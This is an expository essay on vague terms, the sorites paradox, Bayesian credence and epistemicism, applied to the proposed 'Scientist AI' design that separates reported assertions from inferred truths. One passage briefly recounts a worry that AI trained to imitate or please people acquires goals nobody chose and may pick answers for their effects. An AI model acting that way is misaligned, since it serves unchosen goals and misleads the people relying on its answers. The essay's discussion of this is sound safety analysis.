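# Borderline statements in AI systems that separate what people say from what is true

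## What is a borderline case, and why does it trouble a system that models truth?

In the philosophy of language, words such as "tall", "bald", "major" and "harmful" are called vague because they have no clear boundary between the things they apply to and the things they do not. Suppose a news report contains the sentence "The storm caused major damage". Damage of 60 million dollars or more is clearly major, and damage below 40 million clearly is not. Surveyors then measure the damage at exactly 50 million. A computer system that judges the truth of statements now has both the cost and the reporter's words, but they don't settle whether the damage was major. More detail about the cost would not settle it either.

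A word is vague if it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply even when all the other facts are known. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a mother cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese, so she works out his body mass index, and if she is still in doubt she can check a weight-for-height chart. If the index settles the question, he is borderline only relative to judging by eye. He is an absolute borderline case if no possible method would settle it, as the storm at 50 million is by stipulation. In 1902 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attributed this kind of uncertainty to speakers' indeterminate habits of language, not to ignorance.

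People can be too quick to call a question borderline. A snake's tail, for example, begins where its rib cage ends, even though the question of where it begins may seem to have no answer. A system that treated every hard question as vague would stop looking for evidence it could have found.

The storm example simplifies in two ways. In real usage of "major", there is no exact point where clear cases end and borderline cases begin, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. The example also uses cost alone as the measure, while a real speaker might weigh deaths, flooded homes and days without power. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, treats choosing and weighing these features as a source of vagueness in addition to where to draw the line on a scale.

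### The sorites paradox

A missing boundary is enough to produce a contradiction. Historians usually credit the discovery to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and the name "sorites" comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap": take one grain from a heap and a heap remains, so, by repetition, a single grain is a heap. With the storm the argument goes like this:

1. Damage of 60,000,000 dollars is major.
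2. If damage of a given amount is major, damage of 1,000 dollars less is major too.
3. Therefore damage of 39,999,000 dollars is major.

Reaching the conclusion takes 20,001 applications of the second premise, each using only the rule that "Q" follows from "P" and "if P then Q". The conclusion is plainly false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), an argument of this kind needs items ordered along a dimension that decides whether a word applies. Neighbouring items must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first item and false of the last. "Old" and "rich" meet these conditions, as "major" does.

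The natural reply is to deny the second premise, that 1,000 dollars never makes the difference. In classical logic, the standard logic on which every statement is either true or false, this denial implies that somewhere on the way down there are two amounts, 1,000 dollars apart, of which the larger is major and the smaller is not. Many people find this almost as hard to accept as the conclusion they wanted to avoid.

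In an informal version of the paradox, the "forced march", someone walks a competent speaker through the series and demands a verdict at every step. This version fits a machine that takes questions one at a time. Suppose we ask the system about all 20,002 amounts, starting from the top. If it can only answer yes or no, and gets the clear cases right, then at some point it will say "no" right after saying "yes" to damage only 1,000 dollars greater. If it answers with probabilities, the numbers can fall smoothly from near 1 to near 0, and one proposed solution of the paradox works by adding up the tiny doubts attached to each step. The smooth fall looks better than the sudden switch, but it leaves open what the numbers in the middle are probabilities of.

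### Ambiguity, context and ignorance

Several other things can make a sentence hard to judge, and they call for different remedies.

"The storm damaged the bank" is ambiguous because "bank" can mean the edge of a river or a place that keeps money, and the speaker can resolve this by saying which she meant. She cannot do the same with "major". If she says she meant "at least 45 million", she has introduced a new, exact term that happens to sound like the old one, in the same way that nobody can make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. Philosophers disagree about whether vagueness is a form of ambiguity. Égré says it is, but with many exact readings that lie close together, while the two meanings of "bank" lie far apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) leans toward separating the two, because both meanings of an ambiguous word are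 definitely meanings of it, while the exact versions of a vague word are only acceptable ways of making it precise. On either view, asking the reporter what she meant does not settle the 50 million case.

Whether "the damage was major" is true can also depend on context. It may be true when a village mayor says it and false when a finance minister says it about the same storm, because the mayor is thinking of a village and the minister of a country. Stating the comparison removes that variation, but "major for a village" still has borderline cases, presumably at much lower costs. The figures of 40 and 60 million apply to one fixed context.

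If someone says "The storm cost more than 45 million dollars" before the surveyors have finished, we are ordinarily ignorant of whether the statement is true, and the survey will settle it. Égré illustrates the difference between this kind of ignorance and vagueness with the sentences "Mary has 11 siblings" and "Mary has many siblings". Counting Mary's siblings settles the first, but even a complete count can leave the second unclear. Some philosophers hold that vagueness is also ignorance, though of a kind no survey could remove.

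A word can be both ambiguous and vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026), a study of how large language models settle open-ended terms, uses "harmful" as its example. The word is ambiguous because it might mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. It is also vague because, even when it means emotional harm, it is often indeterminate whether a particular case counts. A designer who writes a safety rule around the word can remove the ambiguity by listing the kinds of harm she means, but the vagueness will remain. The paper also warns that a model that forces borderline cases into a definite label hides from its users that those cases are borderline.

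### Probability, credence and updating

Systems that model truth usually express doubt as numerical degrees of confidence, called credences. Being 80 percent confident of something means having a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences count as probabilities if they obey three laws. Given a set of possibilities of which exactly one must hold, none may have a negative credence, their credences must sum to 1, and the credence in any statement must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. Suppose that, before any news arrives, the system gives 0.5 to the storm having cost less than 40 million, 0.3 to a cost from 40 up to 60 million, and 0.2 to a cost of 60 million or more. Its credence that the storm cost at least 40 million must then be 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

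The best-known reason why people's confidence should obey these laws is the Dutch book argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates it with a person who has a credence of 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation. If her credences set the prices she is willing to pay, she will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the statement is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so she spends $105 to get back $100 and loses $5 whatever happens.

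The argument depends on exactly one of the two bets paying out. That assumption is safe for "the storm cost more than 45 million". But for "the damage was major", with the cost measured at 50 million, it is not obvious that either bet would ever pay out, so the argument needs further work before it applies. This is why it is worth keeping the words "credence" and "probability" apart.

The standard rule for changing credences in response to evidence is conditionalization. It sets the credence of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the others by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. If the surveyors announce that the storm cost at least 40 million, the lowest band drops to 0 and the other two double, to 0.6 and 0.4. Their ratio stays three to two, which seems right because the announcement favored neither. The starting credences are the prior, the resulting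 ones are the posterior, and the change from prior to posterior is called Bayesian updating. Bayesians disagree about how far the laws of probability determine what a prior should be, and most applications depend on the answer.

A vague sentence is also evidence. Suppose we start again from the original prior, and reporters write "major damage" about 5 percent of the storms in the lowest band, 50 percent of those in the middle and 90 percent of those at the top. When a reporter writes "major damage", we rule out the possibilities in which they wrote something else. Multiplying each band's prior by its rate gives 0.025, 0.15 and 0.18, which become about 0.07, 0.42 and 0.51 when rescaled to sum to 1. The sentence makes higher costs more probable without excluding any band. Égré describes "tall" in the same way. Learning that someone is tall makes greater heights more probable, whereas learning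 that they are "taller than 173 cm" eliminates every height below that.

Then the survey puts the cost at exactly 50 million. The system moves all its credence to that value and has nothing left to update about the cost. Before the survey, it gave a probability of 0.51 to the damage being clearly major. The most exact evidence available has reduced that probability to zero and shown the damage to be a borderline case. A shipowner who learns that her ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" is in the same position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if she concedes this, she also concedes that she does not know the ship to be seaworthy.

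### What someone said and what is true

Recording only what people assert might avoid the difficulty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) takes a step in this direction with a proposed system called the Scientist AI. The system's data includes "The reporter wrote that the storm caused major damage" as a communication act, which records that a named source said something without claiming that it is true. "The storm caused major damage" is a separate true-or-false variable whose value the system has to infer. An unobserved variable like this, which stands for the truth of what someone asserted, is called a factual latent.

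This separation protects well against liars and careless sources, because a false sentence enters the data only as a true record that somebody produced it. But the reporter in the example may be honest, careful and fully informed about the cost. The record of her words and the 50 million figure are both true, yet the factual latent still has to take one of two values, and nothing about the storm or the English language seems to determine which. The separation therefore moves the difficulty from the data to the latent.

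### Three answers

Mahtani's *Vagueness* (2018) lists the epistemic theory, the degree theory of truth and supervaluationism among the most popular theories of vagueness. The system has something different to infer under each theory.

According to the epistemic theory, damage becomes major at an exact cost, the cutoff θ, but nobody knows what that cost is. The sentence about the 50 million storm is therefore either true or false, and the system should report the probability that θ is 50 million or less.

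On the degree theory, truth ranges from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the sentence falls in between, perhaps at 0.5. A system that has the cost and the word's meaning need not be uncertain about anything, and the number it reports measures how true the sentence is.

Supervaluationists hold that the sentence is neither true nor false, because usage gives "major" its meaning and doesn't settle whether borderline costs count as major. The system would then need some way to report that the sentence is neither, which a probability of truth does not by itself provide.

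A user who sees only the output could easily miss the difference between a probability and a degree of truth, since either might appear as 0.5 for the storm. Emerson (2020), in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, a survey of computer models of word meaning, finds little reason to prefer one over the other when only one concept is involved. They behave differently once words combine into sentences.

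## What does the Scientist AI design assume about the statements it judges?

If the Scientist AI reports 0.5 for "The storm caused major damage", its designers mean the number as the probability that the sentence is true. That makes sense only if the sentence can be true or false, and the design has rules about which sentences qualify.

Scientist AI is still a research program at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the stage that prepares the data, for instance, but give no finished algorithm for it.

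The idea goes back at least to Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025). In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they worried that AI trained to imitate or please people picks up goals that nobody chose, and they proposed a system that only explains and predicts. Their design already treated the truth of a sentence as a hidden cause that may help explain why somebody wrote it. They also wanted every query to have a single correct probability, so that the system could not pick an answer for its effects. In a conference talk later that year, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described a "truthification pipeline" that turns ordinary text, much of it false, into statements that are all true. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the same step contextualization in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview. They argue that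 if the internet filled up with pages declaring the Earth flat, a system trained this way would mostly learn more about the people who write such pages.

### From a reporter's sentence to a probability

Contextualization marks every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, outputs of completed computations, and proven statements. Almost everything else is a communication act, recorded with its source, venue and time. The surveyors' reading of 50 million dollars could presumably enter as a factual observation, but the reporter's "major damage" would be a communication act however reliable she is.

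The model behind the system contains a very large number of statements, each with a true-or-false variable. Users can combine statements with "not" and "and". A possible world assigns true or false to every variable. A prior assigns probabilities to causal models, which are programs describing how some variables depend on others, and gives shorter programs more probability. Conditioning the prior on the records yields the posterior. No computer could calculate this posterior exactly, so the plan is to train a neural network, the Predictor, on an objective that only the exact posterior minimizes.

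The Predictor can answer directly or with help from a second component, the Explainer, which proposes hidden statements that might bear on the question. The Predictor gives each of these a probability, and the system averages over them. Under Requirement 4.6 of the paper, when someone has asserted x, the Explainer must include the truth of x among its proposed explanations. Suppose the Predictor gives a probability of 0.6 that the damage was major, and expects the reporter to write "major damage" with probability 0.7 if it was and 0.1 if it was not. It should then expect her sentence with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. Once she has written it, the probability that the damage was major rises to 0.42/0.46, or about 0.91.

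The first of these sums is an instance of the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which studies whether existing language models follow this law without special training, explains that the law matters because a predictor that breaks it gives different answers depending on how someone divides up the question. But a predictor can follow the law even if the hidden statement has no truth value, because the sums come out right for any two-valued variable, including one that corresponds to nothing in the world.

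Requirement 4.6 exists because verified facts are scarce. Bengio told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that on psychology, history and society, there is usually nothing to go on except what people have said, and they often contradict each other. Putting the claim among the explanations makes the network assign it a probability without assuming it is true. Without that step, the system would get little practice with factual questions in these areas and might learn only to predict what people say. People also rely heavily on words like "major" in these areas.

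### Which sentences count as statements

Bengio and colleagues accept a sentence as a statement only if it describes "a determinate property of the world", such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" is invalid because it makes no claim. "Red is the best color" is also invalid because it expresses a preference, though it is phrased as a claim. Adding context makes such sentences valid, and they give two versions of the color sentence that are not equivalent. "Yoshua Bengio said 'Red is the best color'" records an utterance, while "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" describes the preference behind it.

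The first repair turns the storm sentence into "The reporter wrote that the damage was major", which is definitely true or false. A system that kept only this record could still predict what other reporters will write and treat her words as evidence of a high cost.

If the system treated "the damage was major" only as something people say, it could not assess whether the damage was major. It could tell a user only who had said so, or who would. If a second reporter wrote that the damage was not major, the two records would not conflict, since each would accurately record what a reporter wrote. If a relief fund pays out whenever damage is major, the system could not infer from the reports whether the fund owes money. Even in a clear case, such as damage of 2 billion dollars, it could say only that people call the damage major, not that it is. If "harmful" were treated the same way, the guardrail,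 the check that withholds risky outputs, would predict what people would call harmful, although the purpose of asking in factual terms was to avoid relying on what people would say.

The second repair changes the statement to "The reporter considers the damage major". But the reporter was talking about the storm. If the damage turns out to cost 5 million dollars, she was wrong, even though she did consider it major. No similar finding could show that Bengio was wrong about red, so for colors this kind of rewording may capture everything the speaker meant.

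In practice, a contextualizer also cannot always classify a sentence from its words alone. The wording of "Red is the best color" is enough to show that it expresses a taste, but whether "The damage was major" describes something determinate depends on the cost of the damage. At 2 billion dollars it does, and at 50 million it seems not to. The contextualizer would therefore need the facts before it could determine whether the sentence can be a statement about them. Excluding every sentence with possible borderline cases would leave very few. Even the Montreal example would be excluded, because a few drops might fall at the edge of the city, or a drizzle might turn to sleet, and a complete weather record could leave it unclear whether it rained.

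Bengio and colleagues do not discuss this problem. Their paper mentions "ambiguity" and "interpretive uncertainty" but never uses the words "vague" or "borderline". Their 2025 paper comes a little closer when it warns that a small "ambiguity or fuzziness" in safety instructions could have large effects once a powerful system plans around it, but it does not distinguish ambiguity from fuzziness.

### Ambiguity as uncertainty

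The 2026 paper handles unclear language mainly through a property called semantic coverage (Definition 4.5). A Predictor has this property if it confidently rules out the intended reading of a sentence only when the data deductively warrant it. Any remaining ambiguity then appears as uncertainty in its probabilities. This develops a 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that the system should not commit to a single interpretation of its instructions, and should be able to reject an action even if it is dangerous under only some of the plausible interpretations.

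This works well for ordinary ambiguity. In "The storm damaged the bank", the Predictor might assign probability 0.7 to "bank" meaning the river's edge and 0.3 to it meaning the place that keeps money. If the river's edge was damaged with probability 0.9 and the building with probability 0.2, the sentence has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

The same arithmetic works for "major". Suppose the reading "at least 45 million dollars" has a weight of 0.6 and "at least 55 million" has 0.4. If the cost is exactly 50 million, the sentence is true on the first reading and false on the second, so it gets 0.6. But the definition refers to "the intended reading", and the reporter may have intended neither. In that case the weights are not probabilities of what she meant, and the paper gives no other account of what they measure.

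Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn a hidden statement's meaning from everything the statement helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations, measurements, contradictions and the assertions of many speakers. They call this semantic anchoring. A deviant meaning would fit some of this evidence but generally not all of it. Bengio conceded in his talk that he could not completely rule out drift in meaning, and he suggested tests to detect it. The word "major" raises a different problem. A hidden statement could match English usage perfectly and still have no settled value at 50 million dollars, because usage doesn't settle whether "major" applies at that amount.

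The argument for including factual latents also weakens for borderline statements. Bengio and colleagues expect these latents to be central to the best causal models because one fact can explain many assertions. For example, if a compound has a certain property, that explains why chemists in different places report it. But the cost of the storm and speakers' habits explain why some reporters write "major" and others do not. Adding that the damage really was major would improve the explanation only if speakers were somehow sensitive to that further fact. So there might be no evidence for the posterior on the storm sentence beyond the evidence about costs and habits. This objection comes from the logic of the proposal, and nobody has yet tested it on a working Scientist AI.

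### Contested claims

The paper comes closest to covering borderline statements where it discusses contested ones. Philosophers disagree about whether moral sentences such as "torture is wrong" are true or false at all, and a critic could object that contextualization requires taking a side. Bengio and colleagues reply that everyone can agree that "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" has a determinate truth value, whatever the status of the moral claim. They add that if moral claims do have truth values, the system is not guaranteed to find them, just as human scientists are not. They conclude that the accuracy argument gives guarantees only for claims with determinate truth values.

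This acknowledged limit makes the records safe, but under Requirement 4.6 an assertion that torture is wrong still brings back "torture is wrong" as a hidden statement with two possible values. The definition of a communication act may offer a way around this, because it leaves open whether a record is also identified as a claim about the world. Someone could class moral assertions as mere utterances, which would need no hidden statement. Either classification causes a problem for "The damage was major." The model needs a truth value for damage of 50 million dollars if the sentence counts as a claim, but if it counts only as an utterance, the model no longer assesses whether it is true, even at 2 billion.

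### What the posterior has to approach

The prior and the data mathematically determine the posterior, so a statement such as "the posterior probability of y is below 0.7" is true or false even when y concerns something nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions. In his talk, Bengio applied this to future harm. Whether harm will occur is uncertain, but whether its posterior probability lies between 0.9 and 0.95 has a definite answer, which a system with enough computing power could work out. A system with limited computing power leaves a margin for error. If the Predictor's estimate for the storm sentence is 0.60 and its error is at most 0.03, the posterior lies between 0.57 and 0.63, so the statement that it is below 0.7 is true.

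But this is a fact about the system's posterior rather than the storm. A system with a different prior might arrive at 0.3 from the same records, and "the posterior probability is below 0.5" would be true of that system and false of the first. No survey could settle which system was right about the damage.

Several of the paper's other accuracy claims also compare the Predictor with the posterior, so they don't require a fact about whether the damage was major. One is epistemic caution, which concerns unwarranted confidence. At a level of 0.1, a Predictor fails if it reports more than 0.95 where the posterior is below 0.90, or less than 0.05 where the posterior is above 0.10. If the posterior for the storm sentence is 0.6, a Predictor that reports 0.97 fails whether or not the damage was major. The claim that more computing power brings the Predictor closer to the posterior doesn't require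 a fact about the damage either.

Other claims in the paper do require statements to be true or false. The paper assumes an unknown true probability distribution over possible worlds, in each of which every statement is true or false. It also requires that at least one causal model get this distribution exactly right. If the storm sentence is neither true nor false, none of these worlds matches ours, and no model can be right about the sentence. The proposition that the Predictor will come to classify statements correctly, given enough data and computing power, applies only to observable statements whose truth the data settle. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that most statements fall outside it. This gap is modest for a person's intentions, since the person presumably intended something, but there may be no fact about whether the storm sentence is true. Calibration, which is part of what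 they mean by honesty, is also hard to apply here, because it is ordinarily checked by counting how many statements rated at 0.6 turned out true, and a borderline statement never turns out true or false.

Bengio and colleagues endorse none of the three theories of vagueness, so any match has to be inferred from how their model works. The epistemic theory is closest, because every statement in the model has one of two values and a number between 0 and 1 represents uncertainty about which. The degree theory fits worst, because no variable can take the value 0.5, and the conjunction of a statement and its negation has probability zero even when the statement's own probability is 0.5. Semantic coverage resembles supervaluationism in considering many readings at once. But where the readings disagree, a supervaluationist calls the sentence neither true nor false, whereas the Predictor gives a probability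 that it is true.

The designers could answer that two-valued variables are a convenience and don't commit them to any view about English. Their reply on contested claims suggests that they would prefer to stay neutral. They can, as long as they claim only that the Predictor approximates the posterior. If they also claim that the posterior tracks the truth about borderline damage, there must be a truth for it to track, and an exact but unknown cutoff for "major" would provide one.

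## Could a vague term have a sharp cutoff that nobody knows?

According to the epistemic theory, also called epistemicism, "major" has an exact but unknown cutoff θ. Its best-known defender, Timothy Williamson, argued in *Vagueness* (1994) that removing one particular grain of sand turns a heap into something that is not a heap, though nobody can know which grain. If he is right and θ is $47,312,806, then the reporter's sentence about the $50 million storm is true, but neither she nor anyone else could know that.

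A programmer can give a system a variable θ for a vague term's cutoff, with a probability distribution over its value, without believing that the term has a sharp cutoff. Economists do something similar when they model a country's spending with a single "representative consumer" who does not exist. The variable may still yield good predictions and keep the system's answers consistent. But a programmer who thinks there is no sharp cutoff can't describe the system as uncertain about where it is, and must explain what else the probabilities represent.

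### The argument for a cutoff

Williamson's main argument rests on two principles, which Dorr (2005) summarizes in *Williamson on Epistemicism*. If someone's words say that P, the words are true if and only if P, and false if and only if not P. Suppose that "The damage was major" is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, the damage was not major. Since it is not false, it is not the case that the damage was not major. These conclusions contradict each other, so the sentence must be true or false, a property philosophers call bivalence.

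The same reasoning applies to every amount, so each one either is major or isn't, and the sorites series must contain a last major amount. Williamson accepts this as a drawback of the view. In *Vagueness: Two Myths*, Watson (2026) keeps bivalence but denies that it commits anyone to sharp borderlines.

Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, offers two ways to resist the contradiction. The first is open to someone who believes that borderline sentences lack a truth value. On this view, if "The damage was major" is borderline, it is neither true nor false, but "It is true that the damage was major" is false. The two sentences are true in the same circumstances but not false in the same circumstances. So "The damage was not major" does not follow from "It is not true that the damage was major", and the contradiction cannot be derived.

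Wright prefers to deny that borderline sentences lack a truth value. He argues that competent judges may disagree about a borderline case without either being at fault, whereas both would be wrong if the case had a third status that ruled out both verdicts. On his view, a borderline case is therefore one where the verdict has been left open. This lets us deny that any definitely major amount is one dollar more than a definitely non-major one. Unlike the claim that a dollar never makes the difference, this denial does not lead to the sorites paradox.

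So the argument is only as strong as the claim that calling a sentence true adds nothing to asserting it. In a passage that Wright quotes, Williamson also argues that classical logic and its account of truth are much simpler, more powerful and more successful than their rivals. He concludes that it would be sensible to adopt epistemicism to keep them, even if nobody could find a mistake in the objections to it. This will persuade readers only to the extent that they think the rivals give up something valuable, and supervaluationists claim to keep classical logic without bivalence.

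### Why nobody could find it

Anyone who thinks a vague term has a sharp cutoff must explain why no one has found it. Williamson's explanation is that knowledge requires a margin for error. Wright illustrates this with a row of colored patches that runs from red to orange in steps too small to see reliably. To know by looking that a patch is red, you must judge its color reliably, and you can't do that if the next patch, which looks almost the same, is orange. So you can know that a patch is red only if the next one is red too. This means nobody can know by looking that a patch is the last red one, because if the next patch isn't red, nobody can know that this one is.

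The storm example needs a different version of the argument, because the surveyors have measured the cost to the dollar and eyesight plays no part. The argument also faces a logical obstacle. As Dorr notes, if 100 grains can make a heap, that is a necessary truth, so there is no nearby situation in which the belief is false. Williamson therefore locates the possible error in the language. If θ is 47,312,806, someone who judges that 50 million is major is correct. But if English speakers had been slightly stricter in their use of "major", θ might have been 50.1 million, and the same person's judgement, made in the same words, would have been false. Her actual judgement is therefore correct by luck and does not count as knowledge.

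Wright objects that this explains too little. If θ is 47,312,806, damage of 50,000,000 dollars and damage of 49,999,999 dollars are both major, so the cutoff does not fall between them. Nobody knows that either, and the reasoning about neighboring patches does not explain why. The version about language can cover this case only if small changes in usage could easily have moved the cutoff by nearly 3 million dollars, and it can cover the whole borderline range only if they could have moved it by much more. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, grant for the sake of argument that vague expressions have sharp cutoffs, but still find Williamson's explanation of our ignorance unsatisfactory.

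### A probability distribution over the cutoff

The model needs only one formula. Damage of d dollars is major exactly when the cutoff is at d or below it, so

P(damage d is major) = P(θ ≤ d).

Suppose the system's only information about θ is that it lies between 40 and 60 million, and the system treats every value in that range as equally likely. The probability that damage of 50 million is major is then 10/20, or 0.5, and for 55 million it is 15/20, or 0.75. The probability is 0 below 40 million and 1 from 60 million up.

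The answers are consistent because the same θ applies to every storm. "Damage of 50 million is major but damage of 55 million is not" has probability 0, since no cutoff would make it true. "Damage of 55 million is major but damage of 50 million is not" has probability 0.25, the probability that θ falls between the two amounts. A system that stored a separate probability for each storm and multiplied them as if they were independent would get both answers wrong.

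The model also gives a solution to the sorites paradox. Suppose the argument goes from 60 million down to 40 million in 20 steps of one million. Each step uses a premise such as "If damage of 53 million is major, so is damage of 52 million", read as ruling out only the case where the larger amount is major and the smaller is not. This premise is false only if θ is above 52 million and no higher than 53 million, which has a probability of 1/20. Each of the 20 premises therefore has probability 0.95, but the conclusion that damage of 40 million is major has probability 0.

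The argument is valid, but the uncertainties of its premises add up. The uncertainty of a statement is 1 minus its probability, and each of the 20 premises has an uncertainty of 0.05, for a total of 1. The American philosopher Ernest Adams proved that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. This is because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that cannot exceed the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false. After 10 steps the accumulated uncertainty is 0.5, which is exactly the uncertainty of the statement that damage of 50 million is major. Dorothy Edgington applied the rule to vagueness, although she takes the numbers to measure closeness to clear truth, not uncertainty about a hidden cutoff.

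A raffle with 20 tickets has the same structure. Each ticket has a 0.95 probability of losing, but they certainly won't all lose. With steps of 1,000 dollars, each premise about the storm has a probability of at least 0.99995, which may be why people accept the premises one at a time and then find that they have accepted all of them.

"If" can also be read so that the premise's probability is the probability that the smaller amount is major, given that the larger one is. That probability is still 0.95 at the top, but it is 0.9 for the step from 50 to 49 million and 0 for the step from 41 to 40 million. On this reading, the paradox breaks down near the bottom, where someone has already granted that an implausibly small amount is major.

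### Which precise language are we speaking?

The linguist Daniel Lassiter explains what the probabilities are about without assuming a hidden fact about the cutoff. His chapter *Vagueness as Probabilistic Linguistic Knowledge* (2011, in the collection *Vagueness in Communication*) starts from the philosopher David Lewis's suggestion that languages are perfectly precise, but a community's habits do not single out one of them. "Tall" starts at 6 feet in one language, at 6 feet 1 inch in another, and so on. A speaker spreads her confidence over these languages just as she spreads it over ways the world might be. The probability that someone counts as tall is the total probability of the languages in which "tall" applies to that person.

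In Lassiter's worked example, the possible cutoffs for "tall" run from 5 feet 6 inches to 6 feet 5 inches, with most of the probability near the middle. The cutoffs up to 5 feet 10 inches have probabilities of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.09 and 0.14, which add up to a 0.27 probability that a person of that height counts as tall. The probability is 0.5 at 5 feet 11 inches and 0.96 at 6 feet 2 inches. The formula is the same as the one for θ, but the distribution is humped instead of flat, so the probability changes gradually near the clear cases, without the abrupt corners at 40 and 60 million.

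An earlier sketch, Lassiter's *Vagueness, Interpretation, and Probabilistic Belief*, assumed for simplicity that each possible world contains one precise language spoken there. Anyone who knew all the facts would then know the cutoff, which is epistemicism again. The 2011 version drops this assumption and assigns probabilities to pairs of a world and a language. Someone who knows everything about the world can still assign probability to several languages, and no further fact determines which is right. People in a conversation try to coordinate so that their probabilities overlap and settle on a fairly small set of languages.

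The sorites premise, that a small difference never matters, can also be read as either of two claims. The first is about any one precise language, and it is false because such a language has a sharp boundary. The second is that, for the word "tall" as people use it, the probability never jumps from 0 to 1 between neighboring heights. This claim is true and harmless, and Lassiter suggests that people accept the premise because they hear it this way.

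On Lassiter's view, "The damage was major" is true or false only relative to a precise language, unlike "The damage was at least 45 million dollars," which is true or false outright. If the Scientist AI already knew the cost, a posterior of 0.5 for "The damage was major" would mean that the languages that make the sentence true have half the probability. Bengio and colleagues' semantic coverage is similar, but Lassiter does not need the reporter to have intended any one of the readings. He does, however, give up the claim that the posterior approaches a truth about whether the damage was major.

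The model can give the same number to a borderline case and to one where the facts are uncertain. If a storm cost either 30 million or 70 million, with equal probability, "The damage was major" gets 0.5, although neither amount is borderline. The philosopher Nicholas Smith raised this problem using the example of a long-lost brother who is known to be either very tall or very short. Lassiter replies that ordinary probability has the same feature. Someone who knows nothing about two teams and someone who has watched them split hundreds of games evenly both give each team a 0.5 chance of winning, and nobody concludes that either person's 0.5 isn't a probability. This is a fair defense of probability, but a user who reads only "0.5" still can't tell whether another survey of the damage would help.

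A sharp line also reappears when someone has to decide what to say. Lassiter proposes that a cooperative speaker calls something tall only if the probability that it is tall is above some limit, and that a case is borderline when neither the sentence nor its negation passes. With a limit of 0.9 and the flat distribution, damage between 42 and 58 million is borderline, and a one-dollar difference at 58 million determines whether the speaker calls the damage major or stays silent. Sutton, in *Probabilistic approaches to vagueness and semantic competency*, calls this the relocation problem, because a sharp boundary removed from the conditions for truth reappears in the conditions for correct assertion. Lassiter lets the limit vary with the stakes and the speaker. Sutton goes further and treats the rules of a language as reasons that a speaker weighs. On that view we should expect a sharp switch,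 because at some point the speaker has to decide what to do. That seems right, since a sharp switch in behavior is much more believable than a sharp switch in what "major" means.

### Does usage fix a number?

Many people reject epistemicism because they can't see what would make θ one number rather than another. No official set it and no speaker has it in mind. Epistemicists can't appeal to nature either, as one might with "gold", because there is no natural boundary between costs at 47,312,806 dollars. Braun and Sider argue in *Vague, So Untrue* that all the facts that could determine a meaning, including usage, the naturalness of properties and causal links between speakers and things, fail to pick out a single property for the word "red".

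Williamson answers that usage fixes the cutoff, but in a way that nobody can trace. Two communities that used "major" in exactly the same way in the same surroundings would have the same cutoff. But in a passage Lassiter quotes, Williamson says of meaning and use that there is "no algorithm for calculating the former from the latter". In *What makes it a heap?*, Williamson (1996) attributes much of the resistance to this view to the assumption, which he rejects, that all truths must be cognitively accessible from some favored stock of truths. If he is right, a system that had read every English sentence ever written would have all the evidence about usage but no method for working out θ from it.

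This makes the view hard to refute, but it gives no positive reason to think that usage settles the matter. Dorr raises cases where usage is evenly balanced. Suppose the way speakers use "major" favors applying it to the 50 million storm exactly as much as withholding it. Williamson replies that falsehood is the default, so the damage was not major. But Dorr also considers a name such as "Kilimanjaro" that is related in the same way to two slightly different candidates for being the mountain. If the name refers to one of them, a default of falsehood doesn't determine which one. There is a similar symmetry with *i*, mathematicians' name for a square root of −1, because −*i* is also a square root of −1 and behaves in exactly the same way.

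A model can still include θ, but these points count against reading the system's posterior as its best estimate of a value that actually exists. On that reading, the posterior for a borderline statement could have been judged against the truth.

### The metric mile

Grove (2022), in *Some questions about vagueness and metalinguistic uncertainty*, separates vagueness from uncertainty about what a word means. In the paper's example, someone half remembers that a "metric mile" is longer than a kilometer and shorter than an ordinary mile. Her uncertainty has the form of the latent-cutoff model, with θ somewhere between 1,000 and 1,609 meters. But she is not tempted to accept "If a road at least a metric mile long were a millimeter shorter, it would still be at least a metric mile long," because she knows it must be false for some length. She would also readily accept being told that a road of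 0.93 miles is a metric mile and one of 0.92 miles is not. In contrast, "A $4.00 cup of coffee is expensive, but a $3.99 cup is not" sounds wrong whatever price we choose.

With a flat distribution over those 609 meters, the premise about any particular millimeter has a probability above 0.99999, compared with 0.95 for each million-dollar step. The claim that no millimeter ever matters has probability 0, and so does the claim that no million dollars ever matters. The model works the same way for both words, so the small size of each doubt can't fully explain why the sorites premise for "major" seems so compelling.

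Lassiter argued that factual uncertainty can also look like a sorites. He doesn't know how far Big Ben is from the Eiffel Tower, and if he considers one distance possible, he also considers possible any distance a hair's breadth away. Repeating this step seems to commit him to thinking they might be 1 kilometer apart. Grove replies that the paradox does not arise for the distance itself, since nobody accepts that if the towers are a given distance apart, they are also a millimeter closer than that. Lassiter's series is about what he considers possible, and "possible" in this sense is arguably vague itself.

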